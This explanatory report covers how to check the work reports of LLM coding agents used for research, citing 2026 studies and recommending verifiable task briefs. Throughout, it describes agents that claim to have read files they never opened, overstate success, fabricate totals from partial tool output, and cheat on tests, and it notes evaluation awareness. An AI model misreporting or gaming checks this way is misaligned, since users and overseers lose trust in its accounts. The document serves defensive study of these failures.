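# Verifying the outputs of LLM coding agents used for research tasks

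## What people hand to coding agents, and what comes back

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and writing code until it judges a task finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the best-known examples. Programmers were the first to use these tools, but agents can also do research because they can search folders, fetch web pages and run scripts. People now ask them questions, leave them to work for minutes or hours, and receive a written account of the findings. The user must then decide how much of that account to believe.

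### How the loop runs

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, lets it open files and run programs. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists the harness's jobs as managing context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison explains that the harness gives the model instructions that the user does not see and tools that the model can call. His definition in *What is agentic engineering?* is "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

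Suppose someone asks whether a program retries failed network requests. Going by the cycle set out in Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the work would run like this:

1. The harness sends the question to the model, together with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a request for a tool call, for example a search of every file for the word "retry".
3. The harness runs the search and adds the matching lines to the text that the model reads next.
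4. The model reads those lines and asks for something else, perhaps the full contents of one file. The cycle repeats until the model replies with an answer and no further request.

The model receives only the parts of the repository (the folder of code and its history) that its tool calls return. If the programmers named their function "attempt_again", a search for "retry" may return nothing, and the model may treat the feature as missing.

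The loop also has no external check. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary session stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and the user gets back "something it believes works". A finished run therefore doesn't establish that Claude was right to stop.

A session leaves two records, a transcript and a report. The transcript is the harness's log of the prompts, messages, tool calls and their results. The report is the agent's account, written at the end, of what it did and found, and each checkable statement in it is a claim. The harness logs tool calls because they took place, but the model generates the report like any other text, so it can write "I ran the full test suite" whether or not the run happened.

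An agent can also start a second agent, called a subagent, to do part of the work and report back. For example, an agent with forty files to read might start four subagents to read ten each. Its final report then relies partly on their four reports, so anyone checking what happened to a particular file also needs the transcript of the subagent that read it.

In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. In a research task, execution decisions can easily include the choice of search terms, files and statistical test. These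 choices often determine the answer, and the user may never see them.

### The research people delegate

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists searching files and researching topics among the agent's uses, along with writing documentation and running builds. A programmer new to a project might ask where it handles logins, how an unfamiliar module works, or whether any file still calls a function that the team wants to delete. An editor might hand over a draft and ask whether the cited papers support its statements. Someone choosing between two libraries can ask the agent to run an experiment rather than give an opinion, and a social scientist can ask it to analyze a data set.

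Depending on the task, the agent returns a list of places in the code, an explanation, a verdict on each citation, a set of timings, or a table of estimates. Some errors are harder to notice than others. A misread paragraph in a cited paper, unlike a crashed timing script, produces no error message.

### One prompt, seven Markdown libraries

In *Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex*, Willison (2025) described delegating research projects to asynchronous agents, which run unsupervised on a remote server and finish by filing a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a repository. He would write a prompt of a few paragraphs, start the agent and check back about ten minutes later. At the time he was starting two or three such projects a day.

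One of them concerned Markdown, the plain-text notation that programs convert into web pages. Willison had found cmarkgfm, a Python package built around GitHub's Markdown converter, and wanted to know how it compared with the alternatives. In a one-paragraph prompt, he told Claude Code to download cmarkgfm and other popular Python Markdown libraries, read their source code for features, design and run a speed benchmark, draw charts, and write a report in a new folder without editing anything outside it. He named only cmarkgfm, and the agent searched for the other libraries and chose six.

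In the report, cmarkgfm was the fastest library. On a large document, the next fastest, mistune, took 10.0 times as long, and the slowest, marko, took 52.1 times as long. The other four took 12 to 17 times as long.

The claims in this one report have quite different kinds of support. The timings came from code that the agent wrote and ran, which anyone can rerun. The feature comparison came from the agent's reading of seven codebases, and misreading one would not have caused any program to fail. The list of rivals depended on what the agent's search found. If the search missed a popular library, the comparison would be incomplete even if every number in the chart were correct.

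Willison bases his case for trusting such work on running the code. He concedes that language models make things up, but argues that this matters much less for questions about code because "the code itself doesn't lie". If an agent writes and runs a program that does the right things, that shows the task is possible. He adds that an agent's failure to find a way does not prove that no way exists.

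Another of Willison's projects shows why the limit matters. He wanted cmarkgfm to work in Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in web browsers and similar environments. The package contains C code, so the agent had to compile it into a different format. The first attempt failed because the agent had no internet access. On the second, Claude Code stopped halfway, saying that emscripten, the compiler it needed, would take too long. Willison told it to run the compiler however long that took. It then reported that the package depended on a component that Pyodide lacks. He asked whether it could rewrite the package to avoid that component, and it did, producing an 88.4-kilobyte file that loaded and ran. If he had accepted any of the three earlier failures as final, he would have wrongly concluded that the task couldn't be done.

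Running a program shows whether it produced a particular output on a particular machine. Somebody still has to judge whether the program "does the right things." A benchmark can run perfectly and still time the wrong operation, or use a document unlike anything the reader will process.

Willison wrote that he had "not been reviewing these reports in great detail", and that he would not usually publish them without serious editing and verification. He called the collection slop, by which he means AI-generated content published without human review, and kept it in a separate repository. At least one omission was obvious. He had asked for a study of how to tag old blog posts automatically, with a web page to visualize the results, and the agent delivered seven scripts, four files of results and a detailed report, but no web page. A skipped step inside an analysis can be much harder to notice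 than a missing file. His post is good evidence that the pattern is quick and useful, but it gives no error rate.

### How common this is

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public data on real sessions. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from over 700 public code repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The developers had all chosen to install a logging tool, so the sample skews toward early adopters who work in public, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. A language model classified the prompts by type of request. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code or behavior, at 18.2% of prompts, compared with 12.1% for writing new code. Another 31.5% fell into a catch-all "other" category. Shell commands made up more than 45% of the agents' tool calls, and in 48% of Claude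 Code sessions the agent delegated at least one task to a subagent.

Baumann and colleagues also found that users in the Claude Code sessions corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Including interruptions, the figure is 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. User objections are a poor measure of the error rate, since people also object when they change their minds and don't object to errors they haven't noticed. Unnoticed errors are probably the bigger problem in research. A developer can see that a button does not work, but someone who asks how a module works does not already know the answer and may miss a mistake in it.

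Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions counts whole sessions instead of prompts, and it too relies on a model to label them. Anthropic classified 14% of sessions as planning or exploring an existing system and 13% as analyzing data or writing prose. Writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% of sessions to about 20% over the seven months. The study also measured "verified success", which required a judgment that the user's goal had been met and hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or committed code. Answers to research questions often come without such evidence. Among sessions whose users showed at least intermediate expertise, 28–33% met the standard for verified success, although 91–92% succeeded at least partly.

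Adoption was lower outside software when Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 for *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). While 81% had tried generative AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists and 6% in public health. Of the agent users, 97% had AI write data analysis code. Anthropic recruited respondents for a study that offered access to its paid product, which probably attracted people already curious about AI. On the other hand, the question covered only command-line tools, so it missed anyone who used agents solely through desktop apps. The figure is also nine months old, and growth in 2026 has been very fast.

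*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's own records to show that weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. Software work still dominated, but people also used Codex for understanding code, data analysis and research, and OpenAI's own staff used it for research more than outside users did. The tasks also grew. In a 0.1% sample of individual accounts that had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, 35.4% of users in December 2025 sent at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person an hour or more. That share rose to 70.2% by May 2026, and the share for requests of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. Users who send more requests have more chances to send a large one, so the typical request may have grown less than these numbers suggest.

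People also run several agents at once. During one week in June 2026, about a third of Codex users outside OpenAI had at least two running at the same time, and 28.6% of those inside OpenAI had five or more at some point. The agents' reports then arrive faster than one person can read them closely.

### How often agents finish research tasks alone

OpenAI has published the most direct figures on research work, for its own staff. In September 2026 the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It followed this on November 18 with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) relates, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed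 delegated tasks with no human stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models and better choices of task could each explain part of the rise. The remaining 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks include some that succeeded with help. In its September post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. That earlier analysis used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases where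 the outcome was uncertain. OpenAI has since updated its method, but a success rate that omits uncertain cases would be of little use for judging open-ended research, where outcomes are most often uncertain.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, in interviews for the November post, the researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". By then the agents were doing an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher per day.

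None of these figures measures whether the agents' reports were true. An agent can misdescribe a task it finished or accurately describe a failure.

### Three questions about a report

"Is this report right?" combines three questions that call for different evidence. Willison's Markdown benchmark can illustrate all of them.

- Did the agent do what its report describes? If the report states that the agent timed seven libraries and read their source code, the transcript should contain seven sets of timings and the opening of the relevant files. A claim about the agent's work is faithful when the transcript and files support it.
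- Is the result correct? The agent may have timed all seven libraries, but with a setting that slowed one of them down. The transcript would confirm every step and the ranking would still be wrong. Finding the fault takes a second run, a reading of the benchmark code or a comparison with an independent source.
- Does the result answer the question asked? Speed on one large document may be of little use to someone whose website converts thousands of short comments. To notice this, the checker has to know what the person wanted the answer for.

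Checking only an agent's result, its code or its account of the work can miss errors in the other two. For example, an agent can report a correct figure that it remembered from training and falsely claim to have measured it. It can also write sound code and describe its work accurately, but use the wrong data set.

The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight cases of agents working on scientific software. The agents could update and speed up aging code, but much of the human work moved from writing code to verifying results. A test can show that the new program gives the same output as the old one. If the old program used the wrong equation, the new one will pass that test while repeating the mistake.

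## How often an agent misreports its own work

Comparing an agent's report with its transcript can often show whether the agent did what it reported. Several research groups made this comparison in 2026, and all found that false accounts were common. The rates ranged from about one report in seven to more than half, because the groups studied different tasks and counted different things as false.

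### Reviews of files the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) reports the most controlled measurement of how often agents misreport their work. Its test, OverclaimBench, was released in September and checks for overclaims, which are cases where an agent reports doing work that its own transcript shows it did not do. This definition does not depend on the model's intent or the quality of the finished work.

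Each agent received a folder of files and had to write a one-page brief about it. The researchers had planted defects in every folder to see whether the agent would find them.

| Task | Files in scope | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4, including stored card numbers |
| Review the configuration of a company's servers | 100 | 1, a fraud alarm with its response switched off |
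| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4, including a permission check that covers only the first account in a batch |
| Check mathematical proofs before sign-off | 240 | 3 incorrect proof steps |
| Plan a software team's next period of work from its backlog | 519 | 3, including a backup job that signals success while failing |

The prompts asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review and gave it no reason to hide anything. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs.

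A program measured coverage, the share of the material that the agent opened or read. For each file, it listed the lines that appear nowhere else in the folder. A file counted as "touched" if at least one of those lines appeared in a tool result, whether the main agent or a subagent made the call. A search that returned one such line from a 500-line file was therefore enough, but a directory listing that showed only the filename was not. The program also measured how many of the unique lines the agent had read. It counted a planted defect as read only if every line needed to recognize it had appeared in a tool result.

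Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. That alone is not misreporting, since searching or sampling can be a sensible way to review a large folder if the report discloses it. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore compared each incomplete run's report with the list of touched and untouched files, and gave the run one of three labels:

- Overclaim (52.8% of incomplete runs): the report explicitly claimed a full reading that included files the agent never touched.
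- Omission (27.5%): the report made no such claim but did not mention the gap.
- Admission (19.6%): the report disclosed that the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues classify both overclaims and omissions as misleading. Together, these made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs. The judge labeled every incomplete run eight times and gave the same label each time in 91.1% of cases. Most of the disagreements were between overclaim and omission, so they barely affect the combined figure.

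Some overclaims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had not touched 46 of them, including the one with the defect that its review missed.

Omissions can be harder to spot because every statement may be true. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a file does not show its text to the model, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. In contrast, Opus 5 disclosed in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and called the unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

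The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and the models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but didn't mention the gap in 54. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed full coverage. A reader who looks only for claims such as "I read every file" would therefore catch Opus 5's misleading reports but miss most of Grok-4.6's.

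Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding, with large, nested folders and evidence for some defects spread across several files, because simpler material did not reliably produce overclaims. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and would probably be lower for a question that takes three files to answer. But people often delegate a review because it is long and tedious. Every folder fit within the proprietary models' context windows, and the largest took up 76% of the smallest of those windows. The tasks were refined mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

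### What the incomplete reviews missed

An agent could skip files and still find everything important. The planted defects show how often that happened:

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete had the highest miss rate, partly because admissions were more common in the proof task, where defects were hardest to detect. The same mixing of tasks could affect the other comparisons in the table. Still, an honest report is clearly not a sign of a thorough review, although the reader of one that admits a gap knows to look further.

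Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, but only 1.8% of the others. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. An agent can therefore truthfully say that it opened every file without having read the lines that show a defect.

An agent can also misreport a file that it has read in full. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. Runs that approved the proof restated the faulty step in its correct form, as though the file had contained the standard argument. They also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. Checking the transcript to confirm that the model had read the whole file would not have caught these errors.

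### When subagents do the reading

Smyth and colleagues tested whether dividing a long review among several subagents would help. They ran another 1,200 reviews with three Claude and three GPT models. Half of the prompts required subagents and half forbade them.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Unique lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
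| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with an untouched file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Share of those runs that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The paper concludes that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty. The last row supports this conclusion, but the number of misleading reports still fell from 276 to 183 because far fewer runs were incomplete. A user who required subagents was therefore less likely to receive a misleading report, but when a review still had a gap, the agent was less likely to disclose it.

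The experiment does not explain why disclosure became rarer. One possibility is that the main agent writes its report from its subagents' summaries, which may not mention the files they skipped. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and known problems.)

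### False claims in everyday sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for false claims in SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions assembled by Baumann and colleagues. Real sessions are more varied than benchmark tasks, and users can intervene in them. One researcher compared each of 435 reports with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%). They did not count a claim as unfaithful just because there was no test for it.

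Of the 162 reports, 62 contained one false claim and 100 contained two or more. The reports averaged nearly six checkable claims each, so a report with a false claim often contained true ones too. Yang and colleagues present the 37.24% as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all sessions.

The study also examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or had corrected after users challenged them. It sorted these by type of error into four categories, with some claims in more than one.

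Overstated success was the largest category, at 69.3%. In one session, a user asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist", without having established that the edit worked. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because each block of database commands began with a comment and the routine discarded any block that did.

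Misreported observations accounted for 13.3%. One agent added four items to a to-do list of six and reported 14 pending items. Another ran a code checker, kept only the output line with the number of files checked (236), and reported "All clean". That line appears whether or not the checker finds problems, and a later run found a problem.

Faulty technical explanations made up 12.4%. In one case, an app was playing no sound, and a subagent suggested that one audio component might not be receiving any. In the final report, this suggestion became a definite claim that the component "doesn't carry audio data", although no test had isolated it as the cause.

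In the remaining 8.3%, the agent attributed real evidence to the wrong thing. For example, after pushing a fix, an agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was of the older version, which was still running.

These shares cover only errors that users noticed and agents acknowledged, so they probably overstate visible failures relative to wrong explanations. Explanations and observations also make up much of a research report, so the mix of errors in research could be quite different.

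The false claims often came with real evidence of work. In one case the agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to the wrong repository, an error the tests could not have caught.

After a user challenged the agent, fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times include the agent's responses and commands but not the user's reading and thinking. They also exclude false claims that nobody caught, which could waste much more time.

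*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covered far more sessions in less detail. The study used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done, and kept 16,118 episodes. Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of them. Only breaking an explicit instruction and misreading the request were more common. Because this is a share of complaints, it does not measure how often agents' reports were false. Agents corrected themselves unprompted in about 3% of all episodes with a visible resolution, which suggests that users cannot rely on them to admit mistakes.

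Between February 2025 and April 2026, objections of all kinds became less frequent, but the share involving inaccurate self-reports grew. Agents' reporting may have improved more slowly than their coding. Some of the growth may also come from the spread of command-line agents, where inaccurate self-reports made up a larger share of objections (26.66%, against 20.36% in code editors). The upward trend was not statistically significant within either setting.

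Tang and colleagues included SWE-chat sessions in their data, and Yang and colleagues took their challenged claims from Tang's annotations. Because the data overlap, the agreement between their results is weaker confirmation than it would be if the data sets were independent.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build other agents to a specification. Of the 61 final reports checked, nine made claims of completion that the records contradicted. All nine announced success, and none were among the reports that admitted partial failure.

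Their results also show that an accurate report can still mislead. In eleven runs, the newly built agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples available during development, but those agents averaged 9.9 on new cases. A user given an accurate report of the development score would have greatly overestimated how well the agent worked.

These findings are consistent with the high success ratings in Anthropic's study of ordinary sessions, because a session can produce something useful even if its report contains a false claim. Rating a whole session is also a much coarser test than checking each claim against the records.

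### What reports leave out

Even a report with no false statements describes only a small part of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared what agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

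A summary has to be shorter than a log, so most of this omission is unavoidable. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a brief report barely helps predict whether the work will need correction.

They also asked whether an agent that departs from its plan tends to report the plan instead of what it did. To compare the three records, they converted each into a sequence of broad action types, such as "read", "write" and "execute". They then found the longest common subsequence (LCS) of each pair, the longest series of steps that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. This gave two measures:

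- Divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan
- Repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ length of report

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs them. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is one third. If the report describes all three steps, all three match the plan but only two match the log, so repair is also one third. A positive repair score means that the report resembles the plan more closely than it resembles the work done.

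The median repair score across all sessions was zero, but scores rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when agents abandon the plan, their reports drift back toward it.

Some of that correlation follows from how the scores are calculated. If every planned step appears in the log in order, the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, so repair cannot be positive. As divergence grows, the highest possible repair score grows too. Some correlation could therefore arise even if agents had no tendency to report their plans, so the 0.55 figure is weaker evidence for drift than it appears.

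Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's individual cases of misreporting are more convincing than their evidence of how often it happens. One agent reported "All tests pass" when its commands had only searched the test files. Another reported creating a pull request, but its log contained no command that would have done so. The model they used to judge claims agreed with hand coding only 56% of the time and usually erred in the agent's favor, so they could not calculate a reliable rate.

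### Incomplete data and invented answers

Sometimes the agent reports a false result because a tool returned only part of the data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studied this by giving four models 30 tasks that involved files, databases and web requests, and deliberately introducing one of nine tool faults at a set point in each run. In 2,100 such runs, the agents reached the right answer 45.6% of the time and failed honestly 37.1% of the time. In the other 17.3%, they presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which the paper calls fabrication.

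How often agents fabricated an answer depended more on the kind of fault than on the choice of model. They did so in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned a plausible but incomplete result, 15.3% when the system refused access to a file, and 13.2% when a service required a login. Agents blocked from a file rarely found the right answer, but they usually reported that they hadn't found it.

In one example, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, without an error message. The agent added them up correctly but reported the result, 32,000, as total revenue "across all rows". The true total was 48,750.

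Kaynar and colleagues then changed only what the tool returned, keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. This is good evidence that the misleading content itself causes much of the fabrication, although the difference was small for the weakest model.

Telling agents to report missing data and never invent a value reduced the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%. It did not help with incomplete results, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent cannot report a gap it has not noticed, even when told to. Making the agents act without writing out their reasoning raised the overall rate to 25.6%. Writing it out seems to give them a chance to notice that something is wrong.

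The four models (two versions of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) are older or smaller than today's best, which may well fabricate answers less often. The most reliable of the four, DeepSeek-V4, fabricated answers in 5.5% of runs overall but in 27.2% of runs with incomplete results. The same problem could easily arise in research, for example when a search returns only its first hundred matches or a web page loads only in part.

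### Why agents overclaim

The leading explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards models for appearing to finish the work. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing description of unfinished work can score as well as finished work, and an honest admission may score lower. A model has little to gain from faking an easy task, but on a long one, doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it. Smyth and colleagues make this argument, and Tang and colleagues suggest something similar based on their session data.

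According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also cite an experiment by Højmark and colleagues (2026), who took versions of o3 from different stages of training and taught each that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader favored. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback can make a model more convincing to evaluators without improving its correctness to the same degree.

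The final link to overclaiming is still a conjecture, which neither Smyth and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested. To test it directly, researchers could train otherwise identical models with different graders, one that sees only the report and one that checks it against the transcript, and compare how often each model overclaims.

OpenAI has tried to reduce misreporting by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs were still misleading. The training may still have had some effect, since the benchmark did not include matching models without it. Admitting that a task is impossible may also be a different skill from mentioning that some files went unread.

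Smyth and colleagues offer a second explanation, that training tasks may usually have been short enough for the model to do all the work it reported. On such tasks, a model that had learned to finish its work would behave the same as one that had learned to say it was finished, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks. If so, training would need tasks on which models fall short, as well as graders that inspect transcripts.

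Another possible cause, suggested by the approved proofs, is that a model recognizes a familiar argument and describes the usual version instead of the one in the file. Smyth and colleagues offer this only as an interpretation.

Greater capability does not seem to solve the problem. Within the Claude and GPT families tested, stronger models were no more likely than weaker ones to disclose an incomplete review. Incomplete tool results have the strongest experimental support of any cause proposed here, but they explain answers based on missing data, not an agent's claim to have read files it never opened.

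### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic's own tests suggest a large improvement on one kind of misreporting. Digital Applied (2026) reports results from the Claude Fable 5 system card for a test in which models summarized coding sessions with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

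Yet on OverclaimBench, Fable 5 was misleading in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs, or about 75%. The contrast may arise because a failed test leaves a message in the session, while an unread file leaves nothing for the model to notice. The experiments with broken tools are consistent with this, since agents handled explicit refusals more honestly than incomplete data. Nobody has tested this explanation on the two Claude results, but they show that a low rate of dishonest summaries doesn't guarantee honest reports about coverage.

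OverclaimBench also predates the current models, so the twelve it tested do not include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or the models announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which came out on November 9. It would be a mistake to apply the older rates to these newer models or to assume that they no longer misreport their work.

Developers give some reasons for caution about their own models. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Both statements concern honesty or alignment more broadly, not how often agents misreport their work.

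Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked a choice the model made to its awareness of being tested, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. A low rate of misreporting in such an audit could therefore understate the rate in ordinary use.

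## Setting the task so that the answer can be checked

Before the agent starts, the user can decide what the agent must cover, what counts as a finding, and what evidence each claim needs. Each of these decisions makes the report easier to check. Asking for an honest account is not enough. Smyth and colleagues told every agent in OverclaimBench to explain how it had scoped its review, and most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

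### Two briefs for the same job

Take an invented example. A software team has a repository of 400 files and wants to remove an old setting, `LEGACY_TIMEOUT`. It needs to know every place where the code still reads that setting. The documentation also cites 60 sources, and the team wants to know whether they support the statements that cite them. Someone in a hurry might write:

> Find everywhere we still use the old timeout setting, and check that the references in the docs are OK.

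The agent might answer that it found eleven uses and that the references look accurate. Both statements could be true, but to find out, the team would have to do most of the work again. A better brief takes longer to write:

> **Job A: the setting**
>
> 1. Find every place where this repository reads `LEGACY_TIMEOUT`. Check all 400 files in `files.txt`, including tests, scripts and configuration. Do not edit them.
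> 2. A read is any line that obtains the setting's value by name, through the helper `get_setting()`, or by a name built at runtime. Comments and lines that only assign a value do not count.
> 3. Write `reads.csv`, with one row per read, giving the file, the line number and an exact copy of the line.
> 4. Write `coverage.csv`, with one row per file in `files.txt`, giving its status ("read in full", "searched only" or "not opened") and the number of reads found.
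> 5. Save every search command with its complete output in the folder `searches`.
> 6. "None found", "unclear" and "not finished" are acceptable answers. Do not guess. If you run out of time, stop and list what remains.
> 7. Run `check_reads.py` before you finish, and report any failure.
>
> **Job B: the sources (run in a separate session)**
>
> 1. `sources.csv` lists the 60 sources, each with the statement that cites it. Open each source and save a copy.
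> 2. Give each source one verdict: "supports", "supports in part", "contradicts", "no relevant passage found" or "could not open".
> 3. For the first three verdicts, copy the deciding passage exactly and give its page or section. Do not judge from memory or from the abstract alone.
> 4. For each "supports" verdict, look for a passage that would overturn it, and report any you find.

The difference shows when someone tries to check the results:

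| Later check | With the detailed brief | With the vague brief |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent skip any files? | Compare the transcript with `files.txt` | Nobody agreed on a list, so a skipped folder may have been out of scope |
| Is each reported read real? | Open the file at the given line | Search again for whatever the agent meant by a "use" |
| Does a source support its statement? | Find the quoted passage and read around it | Read the whole source |
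| Did the agent open all 60 sources? | Look for 60 saved copies or a "could not open" | Reconstruct it from the transcript, if one survives |

The two jobs run separately because an agent given both may not report that the first one failed. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), agents asked to download a file and then do something else tended not to mention that the download had failed. Removing the second task made unreported failures less common.

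### What each part of the brief is for

The team should make `files.txt` with a program, such as the version-control command that lists every tracked file, and record which version of the repository it used. If the agent chooses the list, it can leave a file out of both the list and the review. With a fixed list, the team can check coverage by comparing it with the list of files in the agent's review.

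For large jobs, Anthropic's *Best practices*, its guide to Claude Code, suggests also saving the list to a file, writing a script that starts a new run for each entry, and trying two or three files before doing the rest. Because the script goes through the list, the model cannot skip a file. But a run that is given only one file may miss a read that goes through a helper in another file.

The acceptance criteria prevent later arguments about what counts as a correct answer. Without items 1 and 2 of Job A, the agent could reasonably ignore configuration files or count comments, and the team could not say whether a count of eleven was wrong. If the team chose a definition afterward, it would also be tempted to pick whichever one fit the answer.

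A claim about code needs a file and line as evidence, a claim about a source needs a quoted passage, and a claim that something ran needs the command and its output. Anthropic also recommends asking for the command and its output, because reading the output is faster than running the command again. But output pasted into a report is text that the model wrote, so the brief requires the output as saved files, which a checker can compare with the transcript. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, but someone still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim.

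Allowing an agent to report that a task is unfinished removes a reason to invent an answer. The best evidence comes from coding tests summarized in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026). In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Telling GPT-5 to stop and report the conflict cut cheating from 92% to 1% on simple tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks involving whole repositories. Letting the agent ask for human help reduced cheating on the repository tasks to 9%. In a separate study, Gomez tested eight models and found that a written policy against cheating, combined with a structured way to report problems, reduced cheating from 23.6% to 5.3% with no detectable loss in completed tasks.

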